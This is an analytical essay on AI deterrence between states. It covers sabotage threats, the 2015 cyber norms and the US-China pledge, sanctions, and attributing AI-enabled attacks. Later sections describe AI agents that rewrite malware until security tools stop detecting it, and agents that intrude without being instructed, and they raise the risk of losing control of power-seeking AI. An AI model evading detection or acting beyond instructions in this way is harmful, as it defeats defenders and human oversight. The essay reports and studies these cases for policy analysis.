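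These are one researcher's guesses. Raising each by ten percentage points changes the result to 39%, and lowering each by ten changes it to 15%. Multiplying them also treats the claims as more independent than they are. As Delaney acknowledges, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to fight on.

He argues for the second claim on the grounds that China could not rely on any promise the United States made before gaining a decisive advantage, because nobody could hold the United States to it afterwards. He also suggests reasons to doubt the claim: China may expect to catch up by copying or stealing American models, it may fear retaliation, and no direct conflict between nuclear powers has so far become a major war.

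Wildeford and Delaney develop the point about retaliation by listing seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They find that MAIM lacks four of them, including a clear red line and a shared understanding of the rules. They are uncertain about the other three, including whether an attack would succeed.

Their strongest point is that the target can deter the saboteur. In its 2018 nuclear strategy, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider this before disabling an American data centre. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of ambiguous American threat as evidence that vague red lines can still deter. If they are right, such threats should also help protect American AI projects, which must be vulnerable for MAIM to work.

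A defender of MAIM commented on Wildeford and Delaney's essay that a state need not destroy anything. Stealing a rival's model also counts as an attack, the commenter argued, because the danger lies in the gap between the two countries. A threat of theft is much easier to believe than a threat of missiles. But theft helps only against the danger of domination, and if the stolen system is hard to control, two governments now have it.

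### Who would attack whom

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, 2025), Burdette and Demelash studied three scenarios in which AGI might lead to preventive war, meaning an attack intended to stop an unfavourable shift in power. They judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

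MAIM is based on the opposite expectation, that the country that is behind will attack the one in front. Burdette and Demelash's finding is plausible, because a state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do and might expect to win with fewer losses. The weaker state would be attacking a stronger one over a technology that neither had yet seen. If they are right, the most dangerous time may come after one country has won the race, when MAIM has already failed.

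They later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI quotes its four main variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The odds of attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the change will be rapid and the first state to build it will keep its lead.

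This is a problem for supporters of MAIM. Leaders will take threats of sabotage seriously only if they believe in a decisive advantage, but that belief also makes an actual attack more likely.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also expect disbelief to reduce the risk of war for now, though it may leave governments careless about losing control of AI. They compare a future crisis to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a change it thought would favour its rival. An AI race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

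The comparison with the Cuban missile crisis supports the view that one nuclear power can credibly threaten another. But American leaders had photographs of the missiles, and the threat was only part of the solution. President Kennedy also promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

Scholars disagree about whether AI could change the nuclear balance in this way. In the Perry World House volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive because states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues reply that even if Fearon is right, the fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis.

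If fear drives an attack, a leading state could try to reduce that fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a country whose AI could let it dominate its rivals might convince them that it would not. The reassurance need not be complete. Suppose a government expects to lose 100 if a rival dominates it, and 60 if it prevents this by attacking. It gains by attacking only if it thinks domination is more than 60% likely. Lowering its estimate from 70% to 50% would be enough to prevent the attack, even though the government would still be very worried.

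Delaney's objection about promises applies here too. He suggests that the United States could build a rule into its AI systems that they must not help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that it would restrict itself in this way. Mazarr proposes that the United States use its new capabilities sparingly as they arrive. Rivals could at least observe this restraint, but it cannot guarantee how a government will behave once it has nothing to fear.

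### Using threats to gain time for cooperation

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) asks whether deterrence and cooperation could support each other. It starts with the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume and adjusts them in three steps. The last column adds what the payoffs imply about trust.

| Payoffs | Both hold back | Lone racer | Both race | Lone abstainer | When holding back is the better choice |
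|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As supporters of racing see them | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| After doubting that a lead is decisive | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never; no worse than racing if restraint by the rival is certain |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | If the rival's chance of holding back is above one third |

A lead in AI may not be decisive. An AI might let its owner dominate rivals if it were 15 steps ahead of theirs, but perhaps not if it were only one step ahead. Rivals can also narrow the gap by stealing models or sabotaging projects. A very fast intelligence explosion might open a wide gap, but it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI and so fail to dominate anyone.

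The table also shows that these doubts are not enough to make restraint attractive, because in the third row any uncertainty about the rival still makes racing the better choice. Only the expected benefits of cooperation, such as joint safety research and enforceable rules, make restraint attractive to a state that does not fully trust its rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the ranking of the payoffs to be taken seriously, so the one third is an illustration. Much of their opponents' disagreement is about whether the benefits of cooperation are available.

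They think deterrence could gain time by slowing the most advanced projects, and that cooperation could make better use of that time. The delay would probably be temporary, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers work without large data centres that a rival could attack. Deterrence could also become more dangerous, because missiles might be the only threat left if AI companies learned to block hackers and spies.

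States competing under threat might also train their AI systems to seek power over an enemy, which could make the systems harder to control. Too much hostility could also destroy the cooperation that the threats were meant to gain time for. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore firmly recommend cooperation but remain undecided about deterrence. Their position is reasonable, although they also think agreements would need very strong enforcement and say there are few concrete proposals for it.

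### The beliefs behind the disagreement

Most of these disputes come down to how decisive a lead would be and how likely the leader is to lose control.

| | Leader probably keeps control | Leader probably loses control |
|---|---|---|
| **Lead is decisive** | Strong temptation to race; rivals have most reason to attack | A joint pause may suit both states, but each may race if it is sure the other will |
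| **Lead is not decisive** | Ordinary competition; threats of sabotage are hard to justify | Little to gain from racing; joint safety work suits both |

Tan's model belongs in the top right and takes the rival's decision to race as already settled. Roussel and colleagues start from a similar position but leave that decision open. Fearon's view of nuclear deterrence and Mazarr's expectation that AI will advance gradually both point towards the bottom row.

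Governments will act on their own beliefs about whether a lead in AI is decisive, and the two sides may disagree. If both think it is, each can at least understand why the other might threaten its data centres. Threats are least likely to work if the country ahead regards its AI programme as ordinary commerce while its rival sees it as a bid for dominance.

At present, the United States and China seem to disagree about whether the winner in AI may take everything. President Trump talks about winning, while Mazarr reports that most Chinese experts expect gradual competition. China therefore has little reason to threaten sabotage, so the United States has little reason to fear it.

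## Did norms restrain states in cyberspace?

How governments would react to a rival's lead in AI is still mostly guesswork, but there is a record of how they have behaved in cyberspace. The main cyber powers agreed on voluntary norms in 2015, and the United States and its allies have since responded to some breaches with criminal charges and sanctions. Nobody has created the independent authority that Taddeo wanted, so each government has decided for itself whether to punish breaches.

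### Eleven voluntary norms

UN groups of governmental experts have discussed hacking between states since 2004. The most influential talks, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, ran from July 2014 to June 2015. Experts from 20 countries took part, including the United States, China and Russia. They recommended eleven norms in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015). Most ask states to take helpful steps, such as protecting their own infrastructure or reporting software flaws, while three are mainly prohibitions.

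| Norm | What it forbids | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" | Deliberately damaging or disrupting services such as electricity, in violation of international law | Spying on those systems, or planting software in them for later use |
| States "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used" for wrongful acts | Sheltering hackers who attack other countries | How much a government must know, and how hard it must try to stop them |
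| No harm to other countries' "authorized emergency response teams" | Attacking the computer systems of teams that deal with hacking incidents, or using one's own teams to attack | Which teams count as authorized |

The experts wrote that the norms do not seek to prohibit anything that international law allows. Each government decides which of its infrastructure is critical. Just Security pointed out before the report appeared that the United States counts 16 sectors as critical, including finance and the defence industry.

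The UN's members agreed by consensus to be guided by the report, according to a draft text from the United Nations (2021). Although the experts had agreed on what states should not do, the next expert group broke up in June 2017 without a report of its own. Its members disagreed about whether a state could respond to hacking with countermeasures or in self-defence, and whether the laws of war applied. Cuba's delegate objected that the proposed text would legitimise military action in cyberspace.

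The General Assembly then set up two rival forums, an expert group favoured by the United States and a working group open to all members, which Russia had proposed. Both reached consensus in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms. The experts' report (United Nations, 2021) also explained how states might put each norm into practice.

A second working group ended in July 2025 with an agreement to create a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. It works in five-year cycles and has two groups for specialised topics (Global Partners Digital, 2026). It can discuss norms but has no power to investigate or punish.

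The UN Global Mechanism on ICT security has had a slow first year. Its opening session in March 2026 ended without agreement on an agenda or on who should help to lead the specialised groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reported that Russia used the first full session, in July, to press for legally binding agreements. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the specialised groups to meet on 7–11 December 2026.

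It therefore took eleven years to agree on the norms and another ten to agree on a permanent place to discuss them.

### The pledge against stealing trade secrets

None of the eleven norms forbids hacking a company to steal its trade secrets, although Just Security had discussed a proposal for such a norm. The United States separately obtained a promise from China not to do this, and security companies tracked what happened next, so the promise is the best available test of whether a norm changed a major power's behaviour.

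American pressure built over more than two years. President Obama raised the thefts with Xi Jinping in 2013, and in May 2014 American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with stealing secrets from companies such as Westinghouse and U.S. Steel. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on people and companies involved in serious hacking. That summer, officials indicated that they might use these powers against China just before Xi's first state visit to Washington. According to Segal and Laskai's *A New Old Threat*, Beijing responded by sending Meng Jianzhu, one of the Communist Party's highest-ranking officials, to negotiate.

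On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither the US nor the Chinese government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security, so it would not have prohibited another theft like the recent one in which hackers took the records of 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office.

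The main evidence on compliance is *Redline Drawn* (2016), by the American security company FireEye. It covers 262 break-ins since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed to be based in China or working in China's interests. Of these break-ins, 182 were in the United States and the rest were in 25 other countries. The number active at one time fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). The monthly figures appear to include earlier break-ins that were still active as well as new ones, since they would otherwise soon add up to more than 262.

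However, the decline began in mid-2014, over a year before Xi and Obama made their pledge. The Cipher Brief's *Why Beijing Is Curbing Industrial Spying on the West* puts active operations at more than 60 in 2013, about two dozen at the time of the pledge and "a relative handful" afterwards. If a handful means five, about two thirds of the fall came before the pledge.

The hacking did not stop either. FireEye saw 13 groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In several cases it saw no data leave the network, so it could not tell whether the hackers had broken the pledge, been interrupted or were preparing for something else.

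### Why the hacking declined

Researchers have offered four main explanations, which could all be partly true.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges | The decline began around the time prosecutors charged the five officers | Later charges against Russian and Iranian hackers had no comparable effect |
| Threat of sanctions | China sent a senior negotiator shortly before Xi's visit, and hacking fell further in the same months | The decline began more than a year before the threat |
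| Military reorganisation | Xi was centralising control of hacking and punishing officers who used state resources for private gain | The army's new cyber force dates from 31 December 2015, after most of the decline |
| Better concealment | Work moved from noisy army units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security | American intelligence agencies, which have sources that security companies lack, also saw a decline |

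The threat of sanctions explains the pledge better than it explains the decline. At a September 2025 meeting held by RUSI, a British security think tank, current and former officials thought that the threat of broad economic measures had some influence on the 2015 negotiations, but that sanctions on individual Chinese hackers had little direct effect.

It is less clear that China accepted the norm. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* argues that the distinction between hacking a government and hacking a private company makes little sense to leaders whose state controls much of the economy. China gave up little by signing, since it never admitted to stealing anything. But it later made similar promises to other countries, including Britain and Australia, and endorsed a G20 statement. It had no sanctions deadline to meet by then, so the promises may show some acceptance of the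 norm, or only that such promises are easy to make.

### After 2017

In November 2017, American prosecutors charged three Chinese nationals with hacking three companies, including Siemens, until May 2017. The US Trade Representative concluded in spring 2018 that China had violated the 2015 agreement on espionage (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*).

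Other assessments were less certain. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Foreign Economic Espionage in Cyberspace* (2018) found that Chinese hacking continued "at lower volumes" than before the pledge. Most detected operations against private industry targeted defence contractors or technology and communications firms that serve governments as well as businesses, so China could defend much of this as spying for national security. In April 2018, The Strategist's *Careful what you wish for* found little evidence of blatant breaches. Five months later, The Strategist's *Hacking for ca$h* concluded that China was not keeping its promises to the United States, Germany or Australia.

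Reuters' *Is China violating anti-hacking agreement with the US* reports that in November 2018 Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said he thought China was breaking the agreement, but that attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015.

Segal and Laskai suggest two reasons for the return of commercial hacking. China may have planned all along to resume it with hackers who were harder to catch. Or it may have lost its reason to comply once the Trump administration imposed tariffs, restricted Chinese investment and shut out Chinese telecommunications companies. The second explanation would be a failure of reassurance, because China was being penalized whether it hacked or not. The order of events makes it hard to tell which explanation is right, since the United States cited Chinese hacking as one of its reasons for the tariffs.

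The case partly supports combining norms with threats. The threat of sanctions gave China a reason to negotiate, and the norm covered a kind of hacking that China could stop without giving up espionage. A demand to end all spying would almost certainly have failed. But the arrangement depended on sanctions that the United States could still choose to withhold, and it weakened when relations deteriorated for other reasons.

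### Attacks on critical infrastructure

The norm protecting critical infrastructure was not backed by such a bargain. In December 2015, six months after a Russian expert agreed to the norm, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. In July 2026 British officials blamed Centre 16 of Russia's security service, the FSB, for a failed attack on Poland's power grid the previous winter. The Polish attack could have left 500,000 people without electricity, according to the law firm Willkie (2026).

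These would be clear breaches, because the purpose was to interrupt a public service. China's best-known operations are harder to judge. In February 2024 American agencies and their allies warned that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had entered the networks of energy, water, transport and communications organisations, and had gone unnoticed in some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed it was preparing to disrupt those services in a crisis or war. China denied involvement.

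A lawyer could argue that Volt Typhoon has not yet broken the norm, because preparing to damage a water system is different from damaging it. If the agencies are right about the group's purpose, the access might also serve as a deterrent, since an American president deciding whether to defend Taiwan would have to consider that the war could reach American households.

Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies. It collected call records and, for some targets, the contents of calls and messages. This was a serious loss for the United States, but it was espionage, which none of the eleven norms prohibits. The Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company linked to the group in January 2025. But in December, the *Financial Times* reported that the US government had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the intrusions,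 to protect a trade truce.

No government is known to have used hacking to cause mass casualties. The norm may be part of the reason, but so may fear of retaliation and the difficulty of such attacks. *Rethinking cyber deterrence in a multipolar world* (Hurel and Mott, 2025) finds it unclear whether deterrence has meaningfully reduced attacks on critical infrastructure.

### What charges and sanctions achieved

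The United States has used criminal charges more than any other country. In *Persistent Enforcement*, Hinck and Maurer (2020) counted 24 American cases since 2014 against 93 foreigners suspected of hacking or running influence operations for a state. Only 6% of those charged had been arrested. Hinck and Maurer judged the effect on the governments behind the hackers unclear.

Under the earlier formula, if the chance of arrest is 6%, the penalty must exceed 167 to outweigh a gain of 10. This overstates the deterrent, because prosecutors never charge most hackers. The penalty also falls on the officer who did the hacking rather than on the state that ordered it and gains from it.

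An indictment is more convincing than an anonymous official's accusation because prosecutors must persuade a grand jury or a judge that they have enough evidence. It can also describe the hackers' tools in enough detail for companies to block them. But it may reveal how investigators obtained the evidence, and a hacker who knows about the charges can avoid countries that might arrest him.

Publicity alone has had mixed results. When the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese army unit in 2013, the unit's servers went quiet immediately. An Iranian group also stopped after a report in 2014, but many others carried on, according to Dark Reading's *Disclosure Does Little to Dissuade Cyber Spies*. The article cites the defence company BAE Systems, whose analysis found that exposure had merely led the Iranian group's backers to reassign their resources.

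James Lewis, who advised the UN experts in 2015, came to doubt that naming a culprit was enough. OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work, Will Anything* (2024) quotes him as saying that the hackers' governments "know you're not going to do anything".

CNAS (2021) found that the United States increased its cyber-related sanctions listings from 15 in 2012 to 90 in 2020, while attacks continued. This does not prove that sanctions failed, since more attacks would also lead to more listings.

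The officials and researchers at RUSI's meeting thought the effect of sanctions depended on the target. Russia has sometimes praised officers whom other countries had sanctioned. Iranian hackers have lost access to Western technology and financial services, and North Korean hackers still steal cryptocurrency but find it harder to turn into usable money. Criminals may be the most vulnerable, because they need partners who trust them. After several governments exposed and sanctioned the ransomware group LockBit and police disrupted its operations, its network of partners broke apart. These judgements are plausible, though some came from people who had worked on the sanctions.

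The European Union has been slower to impose sanctions. *Cyber sanctions* (Lausberg, 2026) found that the EU had sanctioned only 17 people and four organisations since creating its programme in 2019. Britain had listed about 82 people and 13 organisations since 2020. All 27 EU members must approve each listing, and many are reluctant to share the intelligence that would justify it. The EU took until 2025 to sanction Russian officers for attacks on Estonia in 2020. Lausberg found little evidence that the listings had frozen significant assets or disrupted the hackers.

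There are signs that governments are responding faster. On 13 July 2026 the EU announced its largest package of cyber sanctions so far, against nine people and four organisations linked to Russian hacking (EEAS, *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem*, 2026). The targets included companies and criminals who support Russian intelligence, and Britain acted in parallel for the first time. The accompanying statement blamed the FSB's Centre 16 for sabotaging critical infrastructure. It is too early to know whether this has changed Russia's behaviour.

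### Patience, contest or accusation

In *The End of Cyber Anarchy?* (2022), the political scientist Joseph Nye argued that states usually need decades to agree on how to handle a disruptive technology. The first treaty limiting nuclear tests, for example, came in 1963, 18 years after Hiroshima. In the meantime, norms can work alongside other forms of deterrence. A state may hold back because it fears punishment, expects to fail, depends on its victim's economy or does not want a bad reputation.

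Nye also compared cyber deterrence to crime prevention in Project Syndicate's *Deterrence in Cyberspace*. Governments can prevent crime only imperfectly, and a burglary does not show that the law against burglary is useless. The comparison is a fair warning against judging norms by their worst breaches, but it also makes his view hard to test, because a supporter can always say the norms need more time.

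Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett argue in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022) that states should not wait for norms or threats to restrain their rivals. In their view, computer networks keep rivals in constant contact, so each can gain an advantage through many small intrusions without starting a war, and a threat to respond later leaves the initiative with the attacker. They recommend disrupting hostile operations continuously, which US Cyber Command calls persistent engagement. They expect rivals to learn from repeated encounters what the other side will tolerate, and they think these tacit limits matter more than declared ones.

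Support for persistent engagement has become the prevailing view among specialists, according to the Stimson Center's *Beyond Denial*. Its supporters can point to the 2018 US congressional elections, when, according to US officials, Cyber Command stopped Russian attempts at disruption. But Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon both expanded after the United States adopted the approach that year. Persistent engagement may have made Chinese operations more difficult, but it did not keep them out of the most sensitive American networks.

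In practice the United States both contests its adversaries in cyberspace and punishes them. In *The US Playbook for Digital Warfare*, Friedman (2026) describes how it came to use sanctions and criminal charges alongside military hacking. He traces this combination to the response to North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures.

In *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), Martha Finnemore and Duncan Hollis argue that agreeing on a text is only an early step in forming a norm, because the members of a group must also come to believe in the norm. Its promoters can encourage that belief with incentives, with persuasion or by making compliance part of belonging to the group.

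*Beyond Naming and Shaming* (2020) argues that accusing a state can help build a norm even if the accused denies everything, because other governments then have to decide whether they share the objection. An accusation helps most when the accuser explains which rule the act broke and others join in. One that identifies only the hacker may help companies defend themselves, but does little to establish what is forbidden.

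The 2014 charges against the Chinese officers fit this account well. The United States singled out commercial theft after Edward Snowden's leaks had exposed extensive American spying, and China accepted the same distinction between commercial theft and other spying 16 months later. Accusations over Salt Typhoon are less likely to create a norm, because the United States wants to keep spying on foreign communications.

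### How an AI norm would differ

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) use the 2015 pledge as a model for AI. They point out that the United States and China could not stop each other from learning to hack, but could agree not to hack for a particular purpose. They suggest a similar joint promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations. They also recommend advance notice of large training runs, modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea.

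If AI norms took as long to agree as the UN's cyber norms, several generations of models would appear before states had settled on a list. The 2015 pledge came faster, about two and a half years after the United States began to press China publicly. Even that may be too slow for a norm that has to be in place before an intelligence recursion starts.

A norm can also go out of date. Better training methods could make a limit on the size of training runs meaningless, whereas cutting off a city's electricity is as easy to recognise in 2026 as it was in 2015. This favours norms about conduct, such as how governments may use AI against each other. Such norms are less helpful with the race itself, where the conduct to be restrained is making a more capable model.

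A norm should be easier to apply to frontier AI because only a handful of American and Chinese companies make the most capable models. Klyman and Piliero describe AI development as spread across dozens of firms, which is true of AI in general but not of these models. FireEye had to follow 72 groups, including soldiers, contractors and criminals, and often could not tell how much control the Chinese government had over them. A government would find it much harder to deny knowing what its largest AI companies were doing.

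But with so few leading AI companies, each violation of an agreement matters more. The 2015 pledge was still useful while 13 groups kept hacking, because any reduction in theft benefited the United States. An agreement to avoid the riskiest kinds of AI research might be worth little if even one leading company ignored it.

The United States could also check whether China kept its 2015 pledge without China's help. The hackers had to enter American networks, where security companies working for the victims could detect and count the intrusions. But a Chinese company could break a promise about how it trains its models without doing anything outside its own data centres.

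## Can the authors of an attack or a misuse be identified?

Security companies could count the Chinese intrusions that followed the 2015 pledge, but they often could not tell who had ordered them. A government that threatens to punish an attack needs to know who ordered it. AI can help, because the company that runs a model can sometimes watch an attacker use it. But AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) also complicate the problem, because they can break into a computer without anyone telling them to.

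### From the machine to the state

Investigators may attribute an attack to a machine, to the person operating it or to the party ultimately responsible. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) points out that naming the responsible party raises legal and political questions as well as factual ones. With AI, it helps to distinguish the operator's employer from the state, since the employer may be a company with its own interests.

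| Layer | Useful evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Network addresses, server logs, samples of the attacker's software | Attackers work through hijacked or rented computers |
| Operator | Language, working hours, reused nicknames and passwords | Attackers plant false clues and steal other people's accounts |
| Organisation | Tools and servers seen in earlier attacks, choice of targets | Groups copy each other's tools, and contractors have several clients |
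| State | Intercepted messages, informants, political motive | Officials may have ordered the attack, encouraged it or looked away |

Taddeo's form of retaliation requires only the machine, but a penalty that hurts the attacker usually requires more.

The Microsoft-funded RAND study *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 19 notable cyberattacks and found no standard method for weighing such evidence. Some clues were false. In April 2015, for example, hackers took the French television network TV5Monde off the air for 18 hours and posted Islamic State propaganda on its social media accounts, but by June investigators had traced the attack to a group linked to the Russian government.

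It can take weeks or years to publicly accuse an attacker. President Obama blamed North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures less than a month after it came to light. American prosecutors took until March 2016 to charge Iranians over attacks on banks that had begun in 2012.

Doubt also accumulates from layer to layer. Suppose an investigator is 95% sure which machine was used, 90% sure who was using it, 80% sure whom that person worked for and 70% sure that a government gave the order, where each figure assumes that the earlier answers are right. The chance that the whole account is correct is 48%. An intelligence agency can sometimes avoid this chain of inferences by intercepting the order, which is why governments can name a state in cases where companies cannot.

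### How much proof each response needs

The confidence an accuser needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a correct response brings a benefit B and a mistaken one does harm C, responding is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is above C / (B + C). Suppose closing a hacker's account prevents 4 units of harm, and closing an innocent customer's account does 1 unit of harm. The company should act if it is more than 20% sure. If a justified military strike brings 5 units of benefit and a mistaken one does 95 units of harm, a government should be more than 95% sure before it strikes.

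Practice loosely follows this pattern. A company can usually close an account on suspicion, under its terms of service. A public accusation has to persuade outsiders. The 2015 UN expert report on cyber norms says that accusations against states should be substantiated, but does not specify how. American prosecutors need probable cause to bring charges and proof beyond reasonable doubt to win a conviction.

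Sanctions can require much less public proof. In December 2016 the United States sanctioned Russian intelligence services for interfering in its presidential election, including by hacking the Democratic National Committee. According to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, the technical report that American agencies released the same day offered little forensic evidence for the accusation. A state that claims self-defence to justify military force must be able to show who attacked it, but international law has no agreed standard for how certain it must be.

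A state is generally legally responsible for a private group's attack if it directed or controlled the group. If it only tolerated the attack, it may have broken the norm against sheltering hackers, which is usually a less serious charge and warrants a milder response.

Attackers may be at risk even before anyone has proof against them. Lin observes that they cannot be confident of staying hidden, and that deterrence in cyberspace is possible only because of this risk.

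### What the host of a model can see

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators exposed themselves by using ChatGPT mainly to write reports for their superiors, according to WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The reports described a fake research centre in Latin America, whose local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for. They also described impersonating a Peruvian education authority to get schools to hold events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian news outlet had reported on one such event, so OpenAI could check part of the operators' account independently.

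Few investigators of ordinary hacking see the attackers' internal reports. But such reports can be unreliable because people write them to impress their bosses, and these operators had asked ChatGPT to find incidents for which they could falsely take credit. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reported that OpenAI could not corroborate all the operators' claims and did not identify who was ultimately behind the campaign.

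The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and published almost 100 articles under their names. According to Instagram's data, one of these personas was based in Iran. OpenAI thought the campaign looked like the work of a commercial firm for hire, but could not identify the firm or its client. Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that OpenAI gave information on both campaigns to the authorities. A government with its own intelligence might be able to identify the firm and its client.

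Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In the most serious espionage case, a Russian-speaking operator targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine's government and drone industry. Anthropic called its findings "consistent with" public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known hacking group. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *KI-Firma Anthropic* (2026) adds that the US government had earlier tied Midnight Blizzard to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Linking the accounts to the Russian state therefore depends on both the resemblance Anthropic observed and the US government's earlier attribution.

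The same case shows how AI can destroy evidence. Investigators often connect attacks by finding the same code in each. This group's AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malicious software and, if so, rewrote the software until it was no longer detected. The skill an attack requires has also become a weaker clue to who was behind it. Experts suspected states of creating Stuxnet partly because so few others could have built it, but Anthropic now finds individuals running campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. In November 2025, it described largely autonomous attacks by a suspected state-sponsored group. By September 2026, every class of attacker it investigated was using similar methods.

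The account used in an attack may also belong to someone other than the attacker. Criminals used one company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the first name in the records would have been a victim's. In another case, a reseller gave dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, access to Claude from a country that Anthropic does not serve. The service they used kept no record of their messages. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* (2026) reports that the reseller returned within days of being banned. Anthropic admitted it could not be certain what the research was for.

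OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use several companies' models at different stages of their work. Each company can then see only part of the activity unless the companies compare records, as Anthropic and OpenAI sometimes do with others in the industry.

The accused can also deny the accusation. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that accounts promoting an organisation called IBI had "very likely originated" in Russia. IBI disputed the press coverage, but CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* notes that it did not address UNICEF's denial of a partnership that IBI still advertised. Journalists can check whether the partnership exists, but they have to rely on OpenAI for where the accounts originated.

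### Open-weight models

When an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has the account details or prompts. Investigators must rely on what the attacker leaves in the victim's network and what intelligence agencies can learn. They had the same sources before AI, but attackers can now use AI to rewrite the code and polish the language that once gave them away.

Operators sometimes reveal their misuse of open models by mistake. Fox News' *China, Iran-based threat actors have found new ways* describes a February 2025 report by OpenAI on operators, apparently in China, who had used or tried to use Meta's models as well as OpenAI's. Meta had published its models' parameters, so OpenAI was well placed to notice this use only because the operators also used ChatGPT. Ben Nimmo, who led OpenAI's investigation, said his team could connect one Chinese campaign's social media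 posts to its newspaper articles only because they saw how the campaign used AI.

Better detection by model hosts may drive attackers to open-weight models. For example, if an attack with a hosted model brings a gain of 10 and a 30% chance of a penalty of 50, the attacker expects to lose 5. A weaker open-weight model brings a gain of only 7, but if the chance of the same penalty is 10%, the attacker expects to gain 2. The host has deterred the use of its own model without deterring the attack. The victim benefits only to the extent that the weaker model does less harm, and that difference shrinks as open-weight models improve.

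### The dispute over copied models

Developers often train a model on the answers of a more capable one, which is called distillation. This is legitimate if the owner of the more capable model agrees. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, accused three Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts to distill Claude without permission. By September, the company had described campaigns by seven Chinese developers. The table gives Anthropic's account of the four largest campaigns for which it published totals.

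| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main evidence, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million, May–July 2026 | A fixed instruction in each request made Claude write out its reasoning; traffic moved to new accounts after a ban |
| Moonshot | 23 million, May–July | Requests that customers had sent to Moonshot's own model, Kimi, arrived at Claude |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | DeepSeek relayed requests from users of certain coding tools |
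| Zhipu | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Claude cleaned up captured reasoning for use in training |

Patterns like these are good evidence that somebody was collecting training data. Outsiders have a harder time verifying which developer was responsible, because that identification relies heavily on Anthropic's private records. Some accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account may point to a shared reseller instead of a particular developer. SenseTime, which was also accused, bought some of its transcripts from data vendors, so it could have obtained those without contacting Claude. The number of exchanges also does not measure how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying.

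Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It competes with these companies, and in its February statement it used the copying to argue for limits on chip exports to China. Its evidence may still be accurate, but sanctions based on it would be easier to defend if an independent party had examined the records.

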